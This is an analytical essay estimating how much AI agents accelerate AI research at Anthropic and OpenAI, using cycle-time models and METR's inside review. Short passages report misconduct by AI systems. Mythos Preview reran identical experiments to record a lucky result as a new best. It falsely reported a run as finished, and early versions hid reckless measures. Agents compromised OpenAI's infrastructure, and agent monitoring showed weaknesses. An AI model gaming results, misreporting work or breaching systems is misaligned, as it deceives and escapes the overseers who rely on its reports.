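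Models now provide some of the technical help that researchers used to get from colleagues. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster with very little explanation. According to Anthropic's June 2026 article *When AI builds itself*, Claude tested one setting at a time and found in about two hours that a debugging option was causing the crashes. Anthropic says this work would normally take two to three days.

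Claude also reviews each proposed change to Anthropic's code before it is merged. Anthropic ran this reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

Agents do best in experiments with a fixed goal and an easy way to measure progress. Anthropic regularly gives new models code that trains a small AI model and asks them to make it run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026, Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast. OpenAI has used Astra to help program Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI designed. Liberty reports that, on selected parts of a model, the AI-generated code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than code written by human experts.

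Open-ended research is harder to judge. In one project, Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model only matched its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it matched a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

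Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in a research project. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each what to do next. A Claude model judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.5. Because the judge was also Claude and Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher could have done better, the results are evidence that Claude is improving, but not that it has better judgement than the researchers.

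Models also make training data, such as the synthetic data used in Mythos Preview's pretraining, but companies publish much less about this than about code.

### OpenAI's two reports

The best-known figure in OpenAI's September report is 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human researcher labour, as of mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so four agents that each run for two hours count as one. Before June, total agent time was lower than human time. "Researcher" includes everyone in the research organisation, even people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

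By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although the company's computing power had grown a lot too.

OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on November 18. By then the average researcher ran agents for 5.7 agent-workdays a day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Median daily use had reached $2,400 in October. OpenAI said the rise could partly reflect a shift to more expensive models.

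The second report also estimated how often agents finish a task without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Estimated time for a person | Unaided success, March | Unaided success, October |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

These percentages apply to the tasks researchers chose to hand over, and OpenAI warned that those choices may have changed. If researchers learned to give agents more suitable work, the success rate would rise even with the same model. Success also varied with the kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs models for users.

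For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded, leaving out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI found that people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. The October figure of 35% is stricter than a plain success rate because it excludes tasks that an agent finished with some human steering.

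### Anthropic's figures, and which models they cover

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase. Before the company launched Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. In the second quarter of 2026, engineers merged 8 times as much code per day as they had in 2024. Anthropic says this increase "almost certainly" overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

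Neither the 80% nor the eightfold figure isolates the effect of unreleased models. Anthropic's staff used several generations of Claude in the spring of 2026, some released and some not. OpenAI also reports totals for its coding agents without breaking them down by model.

| Figure | Compared with | Models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, August | Human working time | All, not separated |
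| OpenAI: 46% unaided success, October | 23% in March | All, not separated; Astra was public by October |
| Anthropic: over 80% of merged code, May | Low single digits in early 2025 | All Claude models in use |
| Anthropic: 8 times the code per engineer, April to June | 2024 | All Claude models in use |
| Anthropic: 4 times the output, March staff poll | No AI | Mythos Preview, unreleased |
| Anthropic: 52-fold speed-up of training code, April | The original code | Mythos Preview |
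| Anthropic: better next step in 64% of cases, April | The researcher's choice | Mythos Preview |

Early access to new models does not explain all of the growth at Anthropic and OpenAI. In a July post on ways to measure acceleration, METR (2026) attributed the eightfold rise to Mythos. But in the last quarter of 2025, before staff at large had Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers were already merging 2.5 times as much code as they used to. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) remarked that agent use took off at OpenAI in 2026 as it did for nearly everyone else, and most of those others had only public models.

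### Why activity is not progress

Agents can run for many hours without advancing the research. If a researcher sets four agents to work on the same bug for a day, OpenAI's measure counts four agent-workdays, whether the researcher keeps one of the fixes or all of them fail.

A success rate is closer to what we want to know, but it isn't a speed-up. Suppose a researcher has ten tasks that would each take three hours, and gives them to agents that succeed 46% of the time. If checking each attempt takes half an hour, the researcher spends five hours checking and about 16 hours redoing the failures. The work takes about 21 hours instead of 30, so it goes about 1.4 times as fast. These numbers are invented, apart from the 46%, and a failed attempt can still be useful, but the example shows how much the speed-up depends on how long checking takes.

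Research also involves many steps that all have to go right, such as thinking of an improvement, building a way to test it, catching the bugs and fitting it into a large training run. As agents speed up some steps, OpenAI expects the steps that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck. Computing power is another limit, because an experiment that needs a thousand chips for a week still needs them even if an agent writes its code quickly. OpenAI therefore doubts that the overall pace of progress will match its figures on agent use, although it says many of its staff believe agents are meaningfully speeding up research.

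Researchers interviewed for the November report criticised agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

### From eight times the code to a research speed-up

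In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, published an estimate of the researcher uplift that corresponds to eight times as much code. Researcher uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to do everything without AI to get as much done as they do with it.

His simplest model uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for output that needs more than one input:

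research output = (code)^β × (everything else)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, about the median of the values people told him were reasonable. He also assumes that AI helps only with code. An 8-fold increase in code output then raises research output by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

Kwa tests a more general formula, in case the original is wrong about how well extra code makes up for a lack of other work, and finds that the uplift changes little. If extra code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers should spend less of their time coding, so AI must have made each hour of coding far more productive for total code to rise 8-fold. In one such case, coding is 23 times as fast, its share of researchers' time drops to 17%, and the uplift is 2.75. If code is a good substitute, researchers should spend most of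 their time on it, and a smaller gain per hour is enough. With coding 4.8 times as fast and taking up 83% of their time, the uplift is 2.91.

In the extreme case, research would need code and other work in fixed proportions. Even instant coding could then at most double research output, and researchers would have no reason to write more than twice as much code. Anthropic's code output rose eightfold, so either extra code is useful even without more of the other work, or much of the new code contributes little. Kwa relies mainly on the first explanation but takes the second seriously.

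He gives three main reasons why 2.83 may be too high. The first is that AI may use more lines of code to do the same job. In an early-2025 METR trial, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing by Kwa's rough middle value of 1.83 would reduce Anthropic's eightfold rise to about 4.4-fold, and the simple formula would then give an uplift of 2.1.

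Researchers may also produce code of little value. Kwa's colleagues have made tools they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of all the dependencies between tasks in a project. Finally, researchers may spend too much time coding with AI because it can be fun. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In the same METR trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

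These problems can add up. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of it is worthless, useful code has risen only 2.7 times (8 ÷ 3), and the uplift is 1.6. Kwa's model can also underestimate the uplift. If AI makes the rest of a researcher's job just 1.3 times as productive, the estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.2. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

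Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5. When he assumes that AI speeds up routine code more than important code, he gets 2.3 to 2.7. An uplift above 2 seems plausible for spring 2026, but most of the evidence for it is a single count of lines of code.

### The dispute over the fourfold figure

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about 4 times, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. The Mythos Preview system card had also mentioned a fourfold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that nobody outside the company could tell what the figure meant.

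The strongest interpretation would be that AI helped Anthropic as much as if everyone there did everything four times as fast, including meetings, thinking and writing. Redwood Research thought this very unlikely. It guessed that the speedup was about 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone, but had little confidence in either number.

Both sides could be describing the same workplace. Suppose a researcher spends half the week coding, and AI makes the coding four times as fast. The coding now takes an eighth of a week, so the whole week's work takes 62.5% as long as before. The researcher is 1.6 times as fast overall, but someone thinking mainly of the coding could honestly answer "four times".

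The poll's wording avoids one problem by excluding projects that staff took on only because AI made them easy. But respondents still had to guess how the remaining projects would have gone without AI, and the METR trial shows how unreliable such guesses can be.

OpenAI's November report includes a similar question that is easier to interpret. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If the alternative was having no agents, this implies that six people with agents are worth about as much as ten without, an uplift of about 1.7. Adding people helps less than making the same people faster, because a larger team has to coordinate more and some work has to happen in sequence. The equivalent gain in speed would therefore be lower than 1.7, much closer to Redwood Research's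 guess than to Anthropic's poll.

Faster researchers do not speed up research by the same factor, because research also needs computing power. Redwood Research estimates the combined effect like this:

speed of research = (speed of labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

If labour becomes four times as fast and computing power stays the same, research becomes about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood Research thinks that about a third of AI progress comes from bigger training runs, which faster research doesn't affect, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. Its own guess is that labour is 1.55 times as fast, which would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. METR later measured a much higher figure of 1.9 times at Anthropic, when staff had better models. Redwood Research's estimates depend on uncertain exponents, and it considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 for labour somewhat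 plausible.

Anthropic said in the system card that AI was "well short" of doubling the overall pace of its progress. Kwa uses the same formula to explain how this could be true even if researchers were more than twice as productive. Under the formula, an uplift of 2.83 for researchers makes research only 1.77 times as fast.

### What early access adds

All of these estimates compare research with AI to research without it. If a company waited for the public launch before using its new model in research, its staff would still use the best model already on sale. The company would therefore lose only the difference in uplift between the two models, and only until the launch.

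In an invented example, researchers are 1.8 times as fast with the public model as with no AI, and 2.0 times as fast with a new model that their company gets 60 days before the public does. In those 60 days, they can do work that would take 120 days without AI, compared with 108 days' worth using the public model. The extra 12 days' worth would take six days with the new model or nearly seven with the public one, so early access gains the company about a week.

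More generally, if staff would otherwise have received the new model at launch:

time saved = length of early access × (1 − old uplift ÷ new uplift)

The next table uses invented uplifts and 60 days of early access.

| Uplift with the public model | Uplift with the new model | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.9 | 3 days |
| 1.8 | 2.0 | 6 days |
| 1.8 | 2.7 | 20 days |
| 1.8 | 3.6 | 30 days |

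Sixty days of early access to a new model can save a team at most 60 days, however good the model is. A team that did nothing until the launch and then used the model would finish 60 days after a team that had it from the start. But the savings can add up if a company gets early access to every new model.

Anthropic's code figures allow a rough estimate of how much Mythos Preview sped up the company's researchers. Kwa reports that code per person was 5.8 times its old level in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Staff got the model on February 24, after 54 of the first quarter's 90 days. If output jumped to 8 times its old level that day, it must have averaged about 4.3 times before then to give 5.8 for the whole quarter. Code output would then have risen by a factor of about 1.85, which means researchers worked 1.36 times as fast as before under Kwa's simple formula.

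Customers waited fifteen weeks for a model as good as Mythos Preview. At 1.36 times the old speed, having it for those fifteen weeks saved Anthropic's researchers about four weeks. After adjusting for limited computing power with Redwood Research's formula, research as a whole gained a little over two weeks. Extra-long AI code affects this estimate less than it affects Kwa's, since Kwa thinks Mythos doesn't write much longer code than the Opus models before it. But the true saving was probably smaller, because the calculation attributes the whole increase in speed to Mythos Preview, when staff were also getting better at using agents and gained access to other new models in the spring.

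Other evidence also suggests that one new model usually makes a modest difference. In *Introducing RSI Bench*, Yi and Gosai (2026) tested models on 45 AI research tasks and measured how much of the gap between a working baseline and the best possible score each model could close. GPT-6.2 Astra closed 29.7% of the gap on average, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, closed 25% to 26%. The older model could do most of what the newer one could on these tasks, though a difference of a few points on a benchmark doesn't measure how much faster a researcher works.

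When OpenAI suddenly restricted its researchers' access to a new model, Astra, they switched much of their work to other models. On August 7, the company confined Astra to higher-security research environments after early signs that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the next week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers used most of the freed chips for other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. These figures cover training and experiments on Astra, not its use as an assistant, and keeping chips busy doesn't guarantee equally valuable research.

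### Did Astra save OpenAI six months?

Thibault Sottiaux's claim that Astra let OpenAI move some of its plans six months ahead, to DevDay, suggests a much larger gain.

Taken literally, this means that if staff got Astra three months before DevDay, they would have had to do nine months of planned work in three, three times as fast as with the previous model. If they got it four months before, they would have had to work 2.5 times as fast. The starting date is a guess, but any plausible date implies a speed-up far larger than the difference RSI Bench found between Astra and the next model, or than the estimate above for Mythos Preview.

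Individual projects may well have gone that fast, especially if they were mostly coding. But Sottiaux said only that "some" plans did, and he had most reason to mention the ones that moved furthest. A company can also bring a launch forward by moving people from other projects, releasing a simpler version or cutting slack from the schedule. DevDay is a conference for developers who use OpenAI's products, so the plans were probably for products rather than for the research behind the next model. Sottiaux also leads one of the products that Astra powers, and customers could already buy access to it when he posted. OpenAI's report, published the next day, was more cautious about the overall pace of research.

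Even if the six-month figure is exactly right, it measures the total benefit of having Astra, and early access was only part of that. Suppose staff had Astra for three months before DevDay, and the public got it two months into that period. If OpenAI's staff had waited for the public launch, they would have worked at the old speed for those two months and had seven months of planned work left. At three times the old speed, that work would have taken another two and a third months, so they would have finished about 40 days after DevDay, still more than four months ahead of the original plan.

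## How long is one turn of the loop?

A turn of the loop that ends with a newly pretrained model probably takes four to six months at the leading companies. A turn that only adds more post-training to an existing model may take one or two months. Both figures are estimates, because companies rarely publish how long each stage takes.

Cycle time, or G for short, has three parts:

G = research with the current model + training of the next model + any delay before staff may use it

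The release lag, R, is not part of G, because once staff have a model, they can start the next turn while the company prepares the launch.

### A worked example

Suppose a company's staff get model A on January 1 and use it for two months of research. The company then spends a month and a half training model B and half a month checking it. Staff get B on May 1, so G is four months. The public gets each model two months after the staff do, so R is two months.

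| Model | Staff get it | Public gets it |
|---|---|---|
| A | January 1 | March 1 |
| B | May 1 | July 1 |
| C | September 1 | November 1 |
| D | January 1 | March 1 |

The loop turns three times a year. If staff could use a model for research only after its release, a turn would take G + R, or six months, so the loop would turn twice a year.

The company would slow down less than the longer figure suggests, because its researchers would keep using the previous model in the meantime. With the uplifts of 1.8 and 2.0 from the earlier example, they would lose only about six days. But most of B's improvement would then be due to the model before A.

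### What the launches show

This company's release lag is constant, so the time between its launches equals the length of one turn of the loop, which is four months. That interval already includes the benefit of using models early, so adding the benefit again would count it twice.

In other ways, the loop is faster than it looks from the launches. Suppose a model takes four months to build and two to launch. Someone who knows this but thinks research use begins at launch will expect two new models a year instead of three. Each launch is also two months behind the company's internal progress, so when the public gets B on July 1, staff have already finished the research for C.

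A company can also skip launches. If this company releases only every second model, its launches are eight months apart, but each turn of the loop still takes four months.

Staff are a generation ahead of the public for a share R/G of the time, which is half in this example. If G falls to two months and R stays the same, staff get B on the day the public gets A, and they are always a generation ahead. Skipping launches sometimes puts them two generations ahead:

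| Cycle time and releases | Time between launches | Staff level with public | One generation ahead | Two generations ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G = 4 months, every model released | 4 months | Half the time | Half the time | Never |
| G = 4 months, every second model released | 8 months | A quarter | Half | A quarter |
| G = 2 months, every model released | 2 months | Never | Always | Never |

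### Why faster research shortens only part of a turn

Better AI help does not shorten every part of a turn equally. We can write the cycle time as

G = W ÷ u + T + D

where W is how long the research would take without AI, u is how many times faster it goes with AI, T is training time and D is the delay before staff may use the model. In the example, W is four months, u is 2, T is one and a half months and D is half a month.

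| Speed of research compared with no AI (u) | Cycle time | Turns per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 2 |
| 2 | 4 months | 3 |
| 4 | 3 months | 4 |
| 8 | 2.5 months | 4.8 |
| Unlimited | 2 months | 6 |

Doubling the speed of research from 2x to 4x shortens the turn by only a quarter, because training and checks would take two months even if research were instant. The turn also depends on the speed of research as a whole, which rises less than the speed of the researchers.

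A company can also shorten training by finding more efficient methods. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note from the research group Forethought, examines this for a future in which AI does all AI research. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model, the company can train a smarter model in the same time, or an equally smart one in half the time.

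Forethought's median estimate is that efficiency would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. Including retraining raises the number to six, because the company uses one doubling to halve its training time. Progress would therefore still accelerate, but the acceleration would take about 20% longer.

Retraining causes a much longer delay if automation arrives suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs. In one version of Forethought's spreadsheet model, without retraining, AI capabilities reach infinity in five months. With retraining, this takes 16 months if the first training run lasts 100 days, and ten months if it lasts 30 days. Real capabilities would reach some limit first, so these figures are mainly useful for comparison with each other.

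Safety problems can make a turn longer. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. A pause like this adds to G, whereas a postponed launch adds only to R. If the example company lost two weeks of training, its turn would take about four and a half months instead of four.

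### When generations overlap

In the example, the company finishes one model before starting research for the next. Real companies don't work this way. As Forethought notes, researchers can keep improving their methods while a model trains.

Suppose the company now does research all the time and has enough computing power to train a model at the same time. Each model still needs two months of research, followed by two months of training and checks. On January 1, when staff get A, the company has already settled the design of B and starts training it, so research done with A can go only into C.

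| Period | Model in training or checks | Research under way for | Best model staff have |
|---|---|---|---|
| January and February | B | C | A |
| March and April | C | D | B |
| May and June | D | E | C |

Staff get a new model every two months, but the first model that A helped to design is C, which arrives four months after A. In this case, one turn of the loop still takes four months, twice the time between launches.

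Few companies will follow such a neat schedule. Staff can use A to fix bugs in B's training run or prepare its post-training, so A may improve B a little even if A came too late to shape B's design. Some research also takes much longer than one generation. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described GPT-5.5 as the result of two years of research. At four months a turn, two years is six turns, and the earliest work would have had much weaker AI help than the latest.

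Because of the overlap, how useful a model is in research is a separate question from how fast the research that produced it went. In September 2026, METR (2026) asked whether using Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research from then on, and separately whether AI had already dramatically sped up the research during the model's development. If a model transforms research, the effect will first appear in the scores of later models.

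### Where the gains behind Mythos Preview came from

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented example of this delay. Its score on Anthropic's capability index was well above the earlier trend. Recent progress was 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on which earlier model Anthropic used as the dividing point.

Anthropic had to work out whether AI had caused the jump, because its safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. It concluded that the gains came from other factors. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". The people behind the advances told Anthropic in interviews that they had not had much help from the AI models available at the time, which were from an earlier, weaker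 generation.

Anthropic called the interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least support in public, because the details of the advance were sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information. The interviews may understate AI's role, because Anthropic would have faced a more serious finding under its own policy if AI had caused the jump, and researchers may prefer to credit themselves. But the developers in METR's early trial overestimated how much AI had helped them. If Anthropic's researchers made the same mistake, AI contributed even less than they thought. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion about automated research than it had been for any earlier model.

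More computing power may also have contributed. The essay cites Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, who guessed that Anthropic had trained Mythos with about 10^27 operations and that better or larger pretraining explained much of the improvement. According to the essay, a run of this size would roughly fit the industry's long-term trend, though it could still be unusually large for Anthropic.

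The release of Claude Opus 4.7 is weak evidence of how long a better research assistant takes to affect later models. Anthropic announced it about seven weeks after its staff got access to Mythos Preview, and nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's comparison of both models with the old trend, quoted in a comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Opus 4.7 scored 1.0 point above the trend line, within the normal range of error, while Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it. The old trend was 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of schedule and Opus 4.7 was less than one month ahead.

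The essay suggests that Mythos Preview probably arrived too late to make much difference to Opus 4.7. This is plausible, since seven weeks had to cover any research that used Mythos Preview, the training that applied the results, and the final tests. But one model with a normal score is weak evidence, because the score would also be normal if Mythos Preview had arrived in time but helped too little to notice.

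METR's later findings are also consistent with a delay. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI help explains about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, but that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. We therefore can't infer from Anthropic's statement about Mythos Preview how much AI contributed to the models that came from research done with Mythos Preview.

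### Using a model before its training ends

Staff can shorten a turn by using a checkpoint before training ends. In the example without overlap, staff get the finished B on May 1. If a checkpoint from April 1 is as useful for research as the finished model, they can start the next turn a month earlier. G then falls to three months, and the loop turns four times a year.

An early checkpoint will usually be worse than the finished model, so the real saving is smaller. If the checkpoint has half of B's advantage over A, using it for a month helps about as much as using the finished model for two weeks. The saving disappears if staff spend the time gained finding and correcting the checkpoint's mistakes.

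Companies do work this way. Anthropic's staff, for example, got an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24. In its article on AI building itself, Anthropic charts this "internal access" version separately from the one it announced in April. In the passage that *Claude Mythos Preview system card* quotes, the versions that seemed to hide reckless measures were also early ones.

Some mistakes would set research back. In one example from Anthropic, Mythos Preview mistook a training run's target for its progress so far and reported that the run had finished. In another case, the model had been asked to make a program faster. It ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeats of identical code in the hope of a lucky measurement, and recorded one lucky result as a new best. A researcher who trusted these reports could stop a run too early or adopt a change that does nothing.

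These examples came from various snapshots, and Anthropic considered the problems broadly representative of the model. Finishing training therefore doesn't remove every risk of using an early version, though it should remove some.

A checkpoint could also help with its own remaining training. An agent running on the partly trained model might find a bug in the next stage of post-training or write practice tasks for that stage. It would then no longer be obvious where one generation of models ended and the next began.

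### Improvements that need no new model

Researchers can get better AI help without a new model by improving the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, manages its memory and organises its work. A change to a prompt or a tool can take effect within days, while a new model takes months.

One of the tests in Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview shows how much this can matter. Models had to make a kernel, a small program that runs on an AI chip, as fast as possible:

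| Model | Scaffold | Best speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Standard | 252 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 190 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Experimental | 427 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Standard | 399 times |

With a better scaffold, the older Opus 4.6 beat Mythos Preview. The comparison covers only one task and uses the best of several attempts. Luck probably plays a large part, since Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor on the standard scaffold. Still, changing only the scaffold more than doubled the speed-up.

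Such improvements have limits. Anthropic asked 18 people whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it already could, and four thought it would have a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on the scaffold. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents. It also thought that persistent feedback and better ways of using the model would not generally fix the model's strange choices and false statements. Several employees had been working on these weaknesses for months.

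People also get better at using a model they already have. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post written shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, estimates that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 times as fast when the post was written. The post attributes the increase to better models, better tools and changes in how staff worked, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

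Post-training takes longer than building a new scaffold but less time than pretraining a new model. A company can add more reinforcement learning to a model it has already pretrained and give staff the result. The Decoder notes that OpenAI built its reasoning models o1, o3 and o4-mini on GPT-4o, rather than pretraining a new model for each.

Dividing the loop into separate turns is a simplification, because changes inside a company can come at any time. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal systems do not need the fixed versions and release dates that customers expect. A company can keep training them on its own data and connecting them to other systems. It is more accurate to imagine several loops running at once. Tools improve over days, post-training over weeks and pretrained models over months, and each improvement can help with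 the others.

### How long real turns take

Few companies publish how long each stage of training takes. The most detailed figures are for Olmo 3, an open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. According to *Olmo 3 Technical Report Summary*, the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version took about 56 days to train on 1,024 H100 chips, with about 47 days for pretraining and about nine for post-training.

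Three more weeks of reinforcement learning produced Olmo 3.1 in December 2025. This raised the model's score on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 72.5% to 78.1%, according to the reference page *OLMo 3*. Another full training run would have taken more than twice as long. Frontier models are much larger than Olmo, but their developers also have far more chips, so Olmo's training times are only a rough guide to how long frontier models take to train.

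| Stage | Duration | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | About 47 days | Olmo 3 |
| Post-training | About 9 days | Olmo 3 |
| Extra reinforcement learning | 3 weeks | Olmo 3.1 |
| Training a frontier model | About 3 months | Forethought's estimate, 2025 |
| Review before general staff access | 24 hours | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Pause in reinforcement learning | 2 weeks | OpenAI, summer 2026 |

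Research is the most uncertain part of G because it has no clear start or end, and a model combines ideas of very different ages. If we assume one to three months of research with the current model, Forethought's three months for training, and a delay of only a few days, a turn takes four to six months. A turn that only adds post-training takes about three to eight weeks, with two to five weeks of research and one to three weeks of training. The research times are guesses, and a company could shorten its training by using more chips.

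Anthropic's known dates show how much difference overlap makes. The public got Claude Fable 5 fifteen weeks after staff got Mythos Preview. If Anthropic then took three months to train Fable 5 from scratch, it had only about two weeks left to do research with Mythos Preview, test Fable 5 for safety and prepare the launch, which seems far too short. Perhaps Anthropic had started training Fable 5 before staff got Mythos Preview, built it by continuing to train an existing model, or trained it in much less than three months.

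In either of the first two cases, Mythos Preview came too late to shape Fable 5's pretraining from the start, but it could have helped with the later stages. A turn of four to six months that began on February 24 would have ended between late June and late August. Most staff could use Anthropic's Model 4 by late September, which is late enough for the model to have benefited from a full turn of research with Mythos Preview, but we can't tell from the date alone whether it did.

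## What have evaluators with inside access found?

Outsiders can't judge from launch dates alone whether AI help is making models improve faster. They also need test scores for the unreleased models and some knowledge of how the company built them. METR had both at Anthropic in autumn 2026. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

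The estimate covers only Anthropic. METR and Redwood Research also spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's agents, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny. That exercise was about security, not the speed of research.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's list of what it saw, quoted by Mowshowitz, also includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts of a future model's performance.

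Anthropic had invited METR to do this, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report. METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, but it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing data.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. The estimate therefore depends on scores that Anthropic produced. The lack of access matters less here than it would in a safety test, because a few weeks with the newest model would have told METR little about how fast models had improved over two and a half years. Anthropic could also decline individual requests for information, though METR got more than it had expected.

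Bot Mutiny mentions two complications that METR disclosed. Midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. One member of METR's team had also been discussing a job with Anthropic and declined its offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

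### Why METR dates models by staff access

METR needed a score and a date for each model to measure the speed of progress. It dated internal snapshots from when staff got access to them, so it could include models that had no launch date.

Measuring progress by launch dates would also mix the speed of research with the company's release decisions. Suppose staff get two models four months apart, and the second scores 10 points higher on a capability index. Progress inside the company is then 30 points a year. If the company waits two months longer to launch the second model than it did the first, the launches are six months apart, and an outsider would calculate only 20 points a year.

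A trend is most reliable when analysts date every model the same way. If they dated old models by launch and new ones by staff access, the new ones would appear several weeks too early, and recent progress would look faster than it was.

### How the index works

METR's public evidence consists mainly of AECI scores. An index of this kind estimates how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is at the same time. A common way to relate the two is an S-shaped curve:

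expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

Here c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On this curve, going from 50% to 75% takes as much extra capability as going from 75% to 90%, or from 90% to about 96%.

The curve depends on an assumption about how many easy, medium and hard tasks a benchmark has. If the last few tasks are harder than the curve implies, the score understates how much a model that solves them has improved, and if they are easier, it overstates the improvement. The assumption matters most near the top of the scale, where a few percentage points represent a large difference in capability. Anthropic's models now score near the top on many of its benchmarks, which METR lists as a weakness of the data.

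### The measured acceleration

In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

This interval understates the real uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from METR's choice of models. METR also tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, so the benchmark scores make a doubling plausible but don't establish it.

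The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. If competitors tune their models to the tests, the scores overstate those models' abilities, and there is more reason to trust the estimate based on Anthropic's models alone. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

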